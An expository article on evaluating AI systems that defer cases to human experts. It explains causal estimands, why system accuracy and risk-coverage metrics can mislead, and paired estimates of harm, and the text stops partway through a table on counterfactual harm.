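# Evaluating AI systems that defer to humans: causal methods and the limits of accuracy metrics

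## How a deferring system works and what a causal question about it asks

In a deferring system, a machine-learning model decides some cases and passes the rest to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) note in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that online platforms moderate content this way. An algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the others. The paper proposes a similar system for chest X-rays, in which a model triages the images and a radiologist reads those it passes on. Other researchers have built deferring systems to score sleep stages and to spot animals in camera-trap photographs.

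Anyone who runs a deferring system will want to know whether deferring cases to humans helps. Developers have usually answered with the accuracy of the whole system, which is the share of all cases that the human or the model decided correctly. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) object that this figure lacks a comparison. Counting the patients who recovered in a drug trial is not enough to evaluate the drug, because some of them would have recovered anyway. Likewise, evaluating deferral requires comparing how the deferred cases turned out with how they would have turned out if the model had decided them. This is a causal question about outcomes that never occurred, and a working system may have no record of them.

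### The parts of the system

Each case has a set of features *x*, such as the pixels of an X-ray. The model *f* gives the answer *f(x)*, and the expert *h* would give the answer *h(x)*. "Expert" means any human who decides the cases the system passes on, such as a radiologist, a content moderator or a judge. Writing the expert's answer as *h(x)* is a convenience, because the expert may also know things the model never receives, such as a patient's history.

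A case then passes through three steps:

1. The system computes a reject score *k(x)*. A high score means that the expert is more likely than the model to be right.
2. The deferral rule *g* compares the score with a threshold κ. If *k(x)* is at or above κ, then *g(x)* = 1 and the case goes to the expert. Otherwise *g(x)* = 0 and the case stays with the model.
3. The party that holds the case gives the final answer: *f(x)* when *g(x)* = 0, and *h(x)* when *g(x)* = 1.

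The share of cases that the model decides is the coverage, and the share that the expert decides is the deferral rate. Developers set the threshold κ on separate validation data, either by searching for the value that gives the highest accuracy or by fixing the coverage first and calculating the threshold from it. For a coverage of 80 percent, κ is the 80th percentile of the reject scores, and the 20 percent of cases with the highest scores go to the expert. Fixing the coverage suits an organisation whose experts have limited time.

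This arrangement differs from one in which the model's output is only advice. A judge who reads a computed risk score, for example, still decides every case, so there is no division of cases between model and human to evaluate.

The source of the reject score affects what an evaluator can later find out. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three designs. A separated rejector filters cases before they reach the model. A dependent rejector runs after the model and uses its output, typically a measure of confidence. An integrated rejector is part of the model, which can give "reject" as an answer. With a separated rejector, the model produces no answer for a deferred X-ray unless somebody runs it on that image afterwards.

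### From the reject option to learning to defer

The option to withhold an answer dates from the office automation of the 1950s. In a 1957 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so for an alphabet of *c* characters Chow allowed the machine *c* + 1 decisions, the extra one being to reject. He assigned a penalty to each result, highest for misreading, lower for rejection and lowest for correct reading, and derived the rule with the lowest expected penalty.

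When all misreadings cost the same and all rejections cost the same, Chow's rule becomes very simple. The machine accepts the likeliest character only if its probability reaches a constant β, where

β = (cost of error − cost of rejection) / (cost of error − cost of a correct reading).

Suppose that the loss is 1 for an error, 0.1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading. Then β is 0.9, and the machine rejects every character whose most likely reading has a probability below 90 percent. Chow proved that a rule of this form also has the lowest error rate attainable at any given rejection rate, and he returned to the trade-off between the two rates in 1970. In a 1972 article, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell stated his rule as rejecting whenever the probability of error exceeds a threshold.

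Hendrickx and colleagues later divided the reasons for rejecting a case into ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the features, and novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. Both reasons concern the model. Chow's calculation leaves out the person who must then read the rejected document and how well that person reads it.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) added the human expert to the training objective and called the result learning to defer. Training with a reject option adds a fixed penalty for every case the system passes on. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the loss from the expert's own answer to the case. If the expert's loss is the same on every case, the two objectives are equivalent, so the reject option is a special case of learning to defer. Real experts do better on some cases than on others.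 In the paper's example, a model that screens for melanoma performs badly on the non-pigmented kind. A reject option would send all such patients to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at non-pigmented melanoma, the model should make the prediction itself despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag gave the rule that maximizes accuracy, which is to defer when the expert's probability of being right, given the features, is at least as high as the probability of the model's most likely answer. If the model's answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and the expert's has a 55 percent chance, the system should keep the case. If the chances are 95 and 97 percent, it should defer. Low model confidence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good deferral.

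They also explained why the model and the deferral rule should be trained together. In their constructed example, the cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the model can only draw straight boundaries. A model trained alone on all the data will probably separate neither group properly, but one trained jointly with the rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. Later work, such as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), studies systems that choose among several experts, but the causal framework is easiest to follow with one.

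### Potential outcomes

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman (1923) and Donald Rubin (1974) developed the potential outcomes framework to study treatments. In this framework, every unit has an outcome it would have with the treatment and an outcome it would have without it, and the effect of the treatment is the difference between the two. Palomba and colleagues apply the framework with deferral as the treatment and correctness as the outcome.

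| Causal inference | Deferring system | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One case | One X-ray |
| Treatment, *G* | Deferral: 1 if the expert decides, 0 if the model does | Whether the radiologist reads it |
| Outcome, *T* | Correctness of the final answer, 1 or 0 | Whether the reported finding is true |
| Potential outcome *T*(0) | Correctness if the model decides | Whether the model's reading is right |
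| Potential outcome *T*(1) | Correctness if the expert decides | Whether the radiologist's reading is right |
| Effect on one unit | *T*(1) − *T*(0) | +1, 0 or −1 |

Suppose a patient has healthy lungs, and the model would report pneumonia from the X-ray but the radiologist would not. Then *T*(0) = 0 and *T*(1) = 1, so deferring the image has an effect of +1. The effect would be 0 if both were right or both were wrong, and −1 if only the model were right. The outcome is correctness because that leads directly to statements about accuracy. An evaluator could instead weight a missed pneumonia more heavily than a false alarm without changing the framework.

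The outcome that the system actually produces is

*T* = *G* × *T*(1) + (1 − *G*) × *T*(0).

For a deferred case, the second term is zero and the final result shows only *T*(1), while for a case the model keeps, it shows only *T*(0). Paul Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, because the effect on a unit is the difference between two values and normally only one can be observed. The problem is sometimes milder in a deferring system than in medical treatment. Nobody can both give a drug to and withhold it from the same patient at the same time, but a developer can often run the model on an X-ray that the radiologist has already read.

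The notation also requires assuming that the result for one case does not depend on who decided the others. This would be false if a radiologist read less carefully as the queue grew.

### The running example

Suppose a hospital's deferring system handles 1,000 chest X-rays. The threshold sends 200 to the expert and leaves 800 with the model. The table shows how many the model and the expert each read correctly, or would have read correctly if asked. An asterisk marks figures that a deployed system would not normally reveal.

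| | 800 kept by the model | 200 deferred | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 760 (95%) | 120 (60%)* | 880 (88%)* |
| Expert right | 720 (90%)* | 150 (75%) | 870 (87%)* |
| System right | 760 (95%) | 150 (75%) | 910 (91%) |

System accuracy is therefore 91 percent. The model's selective accuracy, which is its accuracy on the cases it kept, is 95 percent. The 88 percent in the last column is the model's counterfactual score, the average it would earn if it could not defer. These figures can be calculated only if the true finding for every X-ray eventually becomes known. In fields such as lending, the true outcome is often unknown for some cases, because repayment is seen only after a loan is granted.

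On the X-rays that the expert received, the expert is 15 points more accurate than the model. An analyst without the starred figures would have only the accuracies on record, 95 percent for the model and 75 percent for the expert, and might conclude that the expert is 20 points worse. That comparison is misleading because the deferral rule sent the expert the hard images. Difficulty affects both who decides a case and whether the decision is right, and statisticians call this kind of common cause confounding. The model's own accuracy is 35 points lower on the deferred X-rays than on the ones it keeps. This gap has nothing to do with the expert, but it turns the expert's 15-point advantage into an apparent 20-point deficit (15 − 35 = −20).

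The usual remedy for confounding is to compare similar cases, here X-rays of equal difficulty, some decided by the model and others by the expert. A fixed threshold rules this out because every image with a given reject score goes to the same party. Such comparisons require positivity, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of going to the party whose performance is being estimated. A standard deferring system violates this requirement by construction. However, its rule for assigning cases is known exactly, which is an advantage over most observational data. In records of past human decisions, the rule is rarely known, and the data may lack information that guided those decisions (hidden confounding).

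### Identifying a quantity and estimating it

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. Two problems can keep an evaluator from learning that quantity, and more data helps with only one of them.

If the hospital never records the model's answers on deferred cases, the model might have read anywhere from 0 to 200 of the deferred X-rays correctly. Deferring could therefore have changed accuracy on those cases by anything from a 25-point drop to a 75-point gain. Collecting a million more X-rays in the same way would not narrow this range. The effect is not identifiable, meaning that many values of it fit the distribution of the observable data, even if we know that distribution perfectly. Narrowing the range requires another kind of data or a further assumption.

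If the hospital does log the model's answers and knows the true findings, the effect on the deferred X-rays is identifiable and only has to be estimated from a finite sample. If the 200 images are a random sample of the cases the system defers, a 95 percent confidence interval around the 15-point effect extends roughly 5 to 11 points to either side, depending on how often the model or the human, but not both, is right. A larger sample would narrow the interval. Each estimand below has its own conditions for identification, and some are much easier to meet than others.

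### Four answers from one table

With all the cells filled in, the example yields four different figures for what the expert contributes.

| Estimand | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the deferred (ATD) | Expert accuracy minus model accuracy, deferred cases only | 75 − 60 = +15 points |
| System gain over the model alone | System accuracy minus model accuracy, all cases | 91 − 88 = +3 points |
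| System gain over the expert alone | System accuracy minus expert accuracy, all cases | 91 − 87 = +4 points |
| Average effect over all cases | Expert accuracy minus model accuracy, all cases | 87 − 88 = −1 point |

The four are arithmetically related. The system and the model alone give identical answers on the 800 X-rays that the model keeps, so the whole difference between them comes from the deferred fifth, where the effect is 15 points, and 0.2 × 15 = 3. Palomba and colleagues prove that, in general, the gain over the model alone equals the deferral rate times the effect on the deferred cases. The gain over the expert alone comes entirely from the kept cases, where the model is 5 points better than the expert, and 0.8 × 5 = 4. Subtracting the gain over the expert from the gain over the model gives the average effect, 3 − 4 = −1.

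Which figure an organisation needs depends on how it made decisions before. For a platform that used to moderate all its content automatically and now has experts handle a small part of it, the baseline is the model alone. If its numbers matched the example, adding experts would make the platform 3 points more accurate overall and 15 points more accurate on the posts they handle. Managers can use the larger figure to judge what they get for the experts' time, since it means that 200 expert decisions yield 30 additional correct ones.

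For a hospital where doctors used to diagnose every patient and a model now diagnoses some of them, the baseline is the expert alone. Compared with that baseline, accuracy rises by 4 points, or 40 more correct readings per 1,000, and the doctors have 800 fewer X-rays to read. The 15-point effect is not relevant to this hospital because it describes patients whom the doctors would have seen anyway, and the hospital changed only who diagnoses the other 800.

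The average effect of −1 point compares using only experts with using only the model, and neither organisation is choosing between those options. Judging deferral by this average would be harmful, because it would mean dismissing the experts from a system that is better with them than without them. The average does help show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right cases. If the hospital deferred 200 X-rays at random, the expected accuracy would be 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 87 = 87.8 percent, slightly below the model alone. In this example, the expert improves accuracy only because the rule selects images that the expert reads better than the model does.

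Even the effect on the deferred is an average, so it can hide differences between cases. The 30 additional correct readings could come from 30 X-rays that only the expert reads correctly, with none that only the model reads correctly. They could also come from 80 that only the expert reads correctly and 50 that only the model does, in which case deferral would replace a correct reading with a wrong one in a quarter of the deferred cases. The totals can't distinguish these possibilities, but a case-by-case record could. A study can also compute the effect separately for each group of patients, since deferral can help on average while making no difference to some groups or harming them.

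The effect at the threshold is another estimand, but it can't be calculated from the table. It is expert accuracy minus model accuracy for cases whose reject score equals κ. This effect is relevant to deciding whether to defer slightly more or slightly less. It can differ widely from the 15-point average because the X-rays at the threshold may not resemble those with the highest scores.

Comparing a deferring system with the "model alone" can also overstate the benefit of deferral. A model trained jointly with its deferral rule may perform poorly on the cases it was meant to defer, as in Mozannar and Sontag's two-group example, so switching off deferral creates a weak baseline. A platform that previously ran a general-purpose classifier would learn more about the value of switching to the deferring system by scoring that older classifier on the same posts.

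## Why system accuracy, selective accuracy and coverage can mislead

Developers usually describe a deferring system with three figures: system accuracy, selective accuracy and coverage. Two systems can match on all three even though deferring helps in one and does harm in the other. Suppose a vendor offers the hospital in the running example a new system, B, to replace its current one, A. They differ only in that A's model would have read 120 of the 200 deferred X-rays correctly, and B's would have read 160. As before, an asterisk marks figures that are not normally available from a deployed system.

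| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on the 800 kept | 760 | 760 |
| Expert right on the 200 deferred | 150 | 150 |
| Model right on the 200 deferred* | 120 | 160 |
| System accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Selective accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Effect on the deferred* | +15 points | −5 points |
| Accuracy of the model alone* | 88% | 92% |

With System B, the radiologist reads 200 images and gets ten fewer of them right than the model would have. The hospital could raise accuracy from 91 to 92 percent and save the radiologist's time by switching deferral off. The three standard figures can't show this, because they depend only on the answers the systems gave, and A and B differ only in how their models would have answered on the deferred images.

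Each figure still has a use. Selective accuracy, for example, indicates how far to trust a reading from the model. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) suggest that doctors could use it to tell patients the risk of error in such a reading. But none of the three figures compares the model with the expert on the same image.

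Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* that selective accuracy and coverage are also hard to weigh against each other. Suppose one model keeps 80 percent of cases and gets 95 percent of them right, while another keeps 70 percent and gets 97 percent right. Per 1,000 cases, the first makes 40 errors and defers 200 cases, and the second makes 21 errors and defers 300. The second is better only if deferring a case is less than 0.19 times as bad as making an error. Chow's fixed penalty for rejection would decide between them, but someone has to choose the penalty. In a deferring system, the right penalty also varies from case to case, because it has to account for the expert's mistakes.

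A less common metric, proposed by Condessa and colleagues in 2017, does separate A from B. It adds the cases that a model answers correctly to those where it withholds a wrong answer. System A scores 760 + 80 = 840 out of 1,000 and System B scores 760 + 40 = 800. However, these scores would not change if the radiologist misread every deferred image, because the metric credits a model for withholding a wrong answer whether or not the radiologist gives a correct one.

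### Comparing the expert's cases with the model's

As the running example showed, setting the expert's 75 percent on the deferred X-rays against the model's 95 percent on the kept ones gives a misleading gap of −20 points. Adding and subtracting the model's accuracy on the deferred X-rays splits this gap into two parts:

E[*T*(1) | *G* = 1] − E[*T*(0) | *G* = 0]
= (E[*T*(1) | *G* = 1] − E[*T*(0) | *G* = 1]) + (E[*T*(0) | *G* = 1] − E[*T*(0) | *G* = 0]).

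Here E is the average over the deferred cases, where *G* = 1, or over the kept cases, where *G* = 0. The first bracket is the effect on the deferred. The second is a selection term, the model's accuracy on the cases it defers minus its accuracy on the cases it keeps.

| | Naive gap | Effect on the deferred | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 75 − 95 = −20 | 75 − 60 = +15 | 60 − 95 = −35 |
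| System B | 75 − 95 = −20 | 75 − 80 = −5 | 80 − 95 = −15 |

The naive gap is the same for both systems, so it can't show which one benefits from its expert. It can also penalise good design. The selection term becomes more negative as the deferral rule gets better at finding images that the model misreads, and if those images are hard for everyone, a better rule makes the radiologist look worse. The term would be zero on average if the hospital deferred images at random. Similarly, Choe and colleagues point out that selective scores represent a model's performance on all cases only if the cases it declines are a random subset.

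A hospital that compares the system with the expert working alone would split the gap differently, using the expert's 90 percent accuracy on the kept X-rays. The expert is 15 points less accurate on the deferred X-rays than on the kept ones (75 − 90), and 5 points less accurate than the model on the kept ones (90 − 95). These differences also add up to −20 points.

Selection can also make experts look more accurate than they are overall. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) simulates three experts who sort news stories into four classes. Each expert starts out perfect on two classes and guesses at random on the other two. If the classes were equally common, such an expert would be right on 62.5 percent of all stories but on nearly 100 percent of those a good router sends them. Dang and colleagues therefore caution that experts' accuracy on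 the cases they receive measures the quality of the routing, and they separately report accuracy on all cases.

### Risk-coverage curves

Selective accuracy depends on the threshold, so researchers often draw a risk-coverage curve to compare confidence scores across thresholds. They rank the cases from most to least confident, keep a growing share of them, and plot the model's error rate among the kept cases (the selective risk) against coverage. If both systems defer the cases with the lowest confidence, the curves for A and B both pass through 5 percent at 80 percent coverage, but at full coverage they reach 12 percent for A and 8 percent for B. The whole curve therefore distinguishes the two systems, but drawing it requires the model's answers on the deferred cases, which are available in a benchmark but may not be in a deployed system.

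The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). For *N* cases,

AURC = (1/*N*) × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ), with *n* = *N*,

where *R*ᵢ is the error rate among the *i* most confident cases. Lower is better. An error at the top of the ranking counts towards every term, and it counts most in the early terms, where the model has kept few cases. Using a formula for these weights in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), one can calculate that among 1,000 cases an error at the very top counts about 11 times as much as one in the middle.

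Traub and colleagues consider this weighting excessive. They propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which defines risk as the number of errors among the accepted cases divided by the total number of cases. An error at the top of the confidence ranking then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The AUGRC is the probability, averaged over all thresholds, that the model errs on a case and the system accepts its answer.

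The two summaries can disagree even on six cases. For example, if the model makes two errors, one score might rank them first and last by confidence, while another ranks them second and fourth. We can judge the rankings by counting the pairs in which an error has higher confidence than a correct answer.

| Positions of the two errors | Misordered pairs, out of 8 | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
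| First and last | 4 | 0.436 | 0.194 |
| Second and fourth | 5 | 0.344 | 0.222 |

The first score misorders fewer pairs and has the better AUGRC, but the second has the better AURC because it avoids an error at the very top of its ranking. The two metrics often disagree in practice. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of the datasets. Some users may still prefer AURC if very confident errors are especially dangerous to them.

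Neither area reflects how serious different errors are. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and hence the same AURC, even when one makes its more serious errors with more confidence than the other. In a hospital, the more serious errors might be missed pneumonias and the less serious ones false alarms.

For a deferring system there is a more basic limitation, which a formula in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) makes plain. If *p* is the model's accuracy on all cases, then

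AUGRC = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − *p*)².

AUGRC depends on the model's accuracy and its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Neither AUGRC nor AURC takes the expert into account.

Suppose System A's score ranked the model's errors perfectly, so that all 120 misread X-rays were among the 200 deferred. No score could achieve a better AURC or AUGRC with this model. But if the signs of disease on those 120 images were too faint for anyone to see, the radiologist would misread them too. Deferral would then correct no errors, and every mistake the radiologist made on the other 80 would lower the system's accuracy. A good risk-coverage curve shows that the score identifies cases the model is likely to get wrong, but whether to defer also depends on where the expert is more accurate than the model.

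### What papers from 2026 report

Studies of models that can decline to answer still use these curves, including some that call the declined cases referrals. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses one where risk is the error rate among the predictions the model keeps. The smears it defers don't enter the calculation, so the curve would be the same whoever read them. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) evaluates language models with a variant that subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking.

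Learning-to-defer papers include the expert in their evaluations. In 2026, their main metric is still usually system accuracy or average loss, despite Palomba and colleagues' objection. Some papers also report the classifier's accuracy on all cases, so readers can calculate the difference between system accuracy and classifier accuracy. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reports system error, coverage and classifier accuracy, and includes two datasets with real human experts.

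A system that defers can beat a separately trained classifier even when deferring makes it less accurate. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, the proposed method reaches a system accuracy of 93.4 percent in classifying forest cover, with other models acting as the experts. A separately trained classifier reaches 92.9 percent. However, the system's own classifier scores 94.1 percent, so deferring lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The gain over the separately trained classifier came from joint training, which produced a better classifier.

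The same paper also shows why a large gain over the system's own classifier can be a bad sign. The researchers tested an earlier training method, asymmetric softmax, on a standard image dataset, using growing numbers of largely redundant simulated experts.

| Simulated experts | System accuracy | Own classifier | Gain over own classifier | Separately trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.0% | 83.1% | +2.9 points | 91.0% |
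| 16 | 82.7% | 77.2% | +5.5 points | 91.1% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 68.0% | +10.3 points | 90.8% |

As experts are added, the gain from deferral more than triples, but the system's accuracy steadily falls. Training with more experts made the classifier less accurate, and deferral recovered only part of that loss. With 32 experts, the system is 12.5 points less accurate than the separately trained classifier.

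Deferring to a second model can also lower accuracy. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives results for small models that pass their least confident answers to a larger one. One version scored 94.09 percent alone and 92.94 percent after deferring a tenth of its cases. The whole loss of 1.15 points comes from that tenth, so the larger model must have been about 11.5 points less accurate than the small one on those cases. A reader who saw only the 92.94 percent could not tell that deferring had lowered accuracy.

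Other papers combine errors and consultation fees into one average loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at a range of fees. Average loss accounts for the trade-off between accuracy and expert time but, like system accuracy, it doesn't show whether deferring helps. Systems A and B have the same average loss at every fee, because both make 90 errors and consult the radiologist 200 times. Yet deferring is worthwhile in A if the fee is less than 0.15 of the loss from an error, and isn't worthwhile in B even if the fee is zero.

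Small gains also need a measure of uncertainty. Palomba and colleagues found that deferring 20 percent of cases in a galaxy-classification dataset raised system accuracy, with an estimated effect of 6.8 points on the deferred cases. The estimate was not statistically significant after a strict correction for the hundreds of tests in the study, and they concluded that deferral would not improve on full automation. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate was positive and would have been significant at the usual 5 percent level without the correction, so deferral may still help.

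### Autopilot and late handovers

Comparing the machine's cases with the human's becomes even less reliable when control passes between them shortly before a failure. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance feature that steers the car and controls its speed while a driver supervises. It therefore doesn't divide cases as a deferring system does, but it can return control to the driver.

In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Teslas that had struck emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes sixteen collisions with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot aborted control less than one second before the first impact. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact.

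If analysts assigned each crash to whoever had control at the moment of impact, they would count a crash like this against the human, and Autopilot's record would look better than it was. NHTSA does not allege that Autopilot returned control in order to improve Tesla's safety figures.

A time window largely avoids the problem. As of 2022, NHTSA's reporting order required companies to report a serious crash if the driver-assistance system had been in use at any time within 30 seconds of it. Later findings show that such a window matters for other kinds of handover too. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have switched off automatic steering accidentally, usually by turning the wheel. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later.

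Assigning crashes correctly doesn't produce a reliable crash rate. Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police in 2021. The agency concluded that the true crash rate with Autopilot engaged was uncertain. Even an exact rate would not show Autopilot's effect on crashes, because drivers choose when to engage it. Estimating that effect would require comparing Autopilot with human driving on similar roads in similar conditions.

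### When system accuracy is the right measure

System accuracy is the right outcome for choosing between two complete pipelines if both run on the same cases with the same experts. Suppose the hospital tests its current pipeline and a new one on the same 1,000 X-rays, and the same radiologist reads every image that either pipeline defers. The treatment is now the choice of pipeline. The hospital sees both potential outcomes for each image, namely whether the current pipeline gets it right and whether the new one does. The difference in system accuracy is therefore the causal effect of switching pipelines on those images. The hospital doesn't need to know how either model would have read the images it deferred.

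Pairing the results also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the current pipeline gets 910 of 1,000 images right and the new one gets 925. Only the new pipeline is right on 40 images, and only the current one is right on 25. The gain is 1.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus 1.6 points. If the hospital had tested the pipelines on two separate groups of 1,000 patients each, the interval would be about plus or minus 2.4 points.

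The comparison assumes that the radiologist would read an image the same way under either pipeline. If the new pipeline deferred twice as many images, the radiologist might tire and read some of them differently, and the hospital would also have to count the extra hours of work.

Most learning-to-defer papers compare training methods to find which produces the best system, and system accuracy on a shared test set is enough for that. Palomba and colleagues' criticism applies when someone uses the same figure to claim that deferring helped. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* makes a sound comparison of this kind between five ways of choosing which of 1,218 prompts to pass to the same larger model, measuring combined accuracy at four deferral rates. It detected no difference between a learned rule and deferring the least confident answers, and the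 confidence intervals ruled out a difference of more than half a point.

A hospital that had to choose between Systems A and B would be right to treat them as equally accurate. Its only mistake would be to overlook a third option, using B's model without deferral, which would score 92 percent and beat both systems. A fair test should therefore include the model alone, the best existing classifier and, where affordable, the expert alone. Testing the expert alone is the most expensive because the radiologist has to read all 1,000 images.

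## When the model's answers on deferred cases are recorded

In the first scenario that Palomba and colleagues consider, the evaluator can run the model on the deferred cases as well as the kept ones. The evaluator then has the true finding and the model's answer for every case, but the expert's answer only for the deferred ones. This scenario fits a team testing its own system, because extra runs of the model cost little and have no side effects. If the system's owner refuses to release the model's answers on the deferred cases, an outside auditor may only be able to estimate an effect at the deferral threshold.

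### Effects on single cases, groups and the whole

For a deferred X-ray with true finding *y*, the effect of deferring is

*T*(1) − *T*(0) = [*h(x)* = *y*] − [*f(x)* = *y*],

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Both brackets are on record, so the evaluator only has to subtract. Averaging over all the deferred cases gives the effect on the deferred, and averaging over the deferred women, or the deferred patients over 70, gives the effect for that group.

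The calculation doesn't require random assignment. The deferral rule tends to defer hard images, but this doesn't bias the result because the calculation compares the model's and the radiologist's answers on the same images. The evaluator needs to know which cases the system deferred, but not their reject scores. The model's answers must come from the version in use at the time, because running an updated model on old images would measure the effect of deferring in a different system.

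The average effect also determines the system gain over the model alone. By the definition of the outcome, *T* = *G* × *T*(1) + (1 − *G*) × *T*(0), so for every case

*T* − *T*(0) = *G* × (*T*(1) − *T*(0)).

The right-hand side is zero for every case the model keeps. Now add up both sides over all *n* cases, of which the system defers *n*₁, and divide by *n*. The left side becomes system accuracy minus model accuracy. The right side becomes the sum of the effects on the deferred cases divided by *n*, which is (*n*₁/*n*) times their average. Therefore

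system gain = deferral rate × effect on the deferred.

This holds exactly in every sample, so dividing the difference between the two accuracies by the deferral rate gives the effect of deferral on the deferred cases.

An estimator is consistent if it approaches its target as the sample grows. Palomba and colleagues call the difference between system and model accuracy an inconsistent estimator of the effect on the deferred. They are correct, since in the running example the difference approaches 3 points while the effect on the deferred is 15. But the difference is a consistent estimator of another causal quantity, E[*T* − *T*(0)], the average gain over all cases. A paper that reports the accuracy of a system and of its own model on the same test set therefore already reports a causal effect, though it may not specify that the effect is an average over all cases. *From Observational Data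 to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) judges medical treatment rules with a defer option by a similar overall measure, the policy value, which covers both deferred patients and those for whom the rule recommends a treatment.

### The paired estimate

Suppose the hospital runs the model on the 200 deferred X-rays and compares its readings with the radiologist's.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
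|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Expert wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Deferring changed the result in 70 cases. It was better in *b* = 50 of them and worse in *w* = 20, so the estimated effect is (50 − 20)/200 = +15 points. Its standard error is

√{[(*b* + *w*)/*n*₁ − ((*b* − *w*)/*n*₁)²]/*n*₁} = √{[0.35 − 0.0225]/200} ≈ 0.040,

which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 23 points. With two separate samples of 200 deferred images, it would run from about 6 to 24. Pairing helps because the model and the radiologist tend to be right on the same images. The formula treats the images as independent, so the interval would be too narrow if some patients contributed several.

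McNemar's test checks whether an effect like this could be due to chance, using only the 70 cases where exactly one of the two is correct. Its usual statistic is (*b* − *w*)²/(*b* + *w*) = 900/70 ≈ 12.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. The choice between versions of the test matters most when there are few such cases. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that this large-sample version and a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, both perform better than the traditional exact test.

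### Cases that deferral makes worse

Deferral improved 25 percent of the deferred cases and made 10 percent worse, which gives the 15-point effect. In the 20 cases it made worse, the model would have given the right answer and the patient got a wrong one.

Without paired records, the hospital could not know this 10 percent figure. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies experiments that show only one outcome per person, such as a website test where each user sees either the old design or the new one. Kallus proves that these experiments can't identify the share of people a change harms, except in degenerate cases, and derives the tightest possible bounds on that share. For the X-rays, deferral harms a case when the model is right and the expert is wrong. The expert is wrong in 25 percent of deferred cases, so the harmed share can't exceed 25 percent. It could be as low as zero, because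 the expert is right more often than the model.

Information about the cases can narrow these bounds. Suppose 50 of the deferred images came from portable machines, and the model read 5 of them correctly while the radiologist read 25 correctly. At most 5 of those 50 images can be harmed cases. The radiologist made 25 errors on the other 150 images, so at most 25 of those can be harmed cases. The upper bound therefore drops from 50 images to 30, or from 25 percent to 15 percent.

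This problem is harder for other ways of combining humans and models. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) considers a system that makes an expert choose from a short list of possible answers. The system causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the list. Only one of the expert's two answers can be observed, because a human can't be rerun like software, so the frequency of harm is not identifiable without assumptions.

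The strongest assumption is that an expert who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it. Harm then occurs only when the list leaves out the right answer and the expert would have found it alone, so records of unaided experts are enough to estimate how often harm occurs. No experiment can verify this assumption. A weaker assumption, that shorter lists containing the right answer make experts more accurate on average, can be tested, but it gives only bounds on the frequency of harm, and these were often wide.

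Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human judgements about noisy photographs, one with 32,431 unaided answers and the other with 194,407 answers chosen from lists. Under the stronger assumption, every setting that restricted the experts' choices caused some harm. The most accurate settings caused harm in more than 1 percent of cases, so a designer who capped harm at 1 percent would have had to give up some accuracy.

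It is less clear that harm should guide the choice between systems. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that a rule based on harm can rank option A above B, B above C, and C above A. They imagine three options for latent tuberculosis and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
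| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
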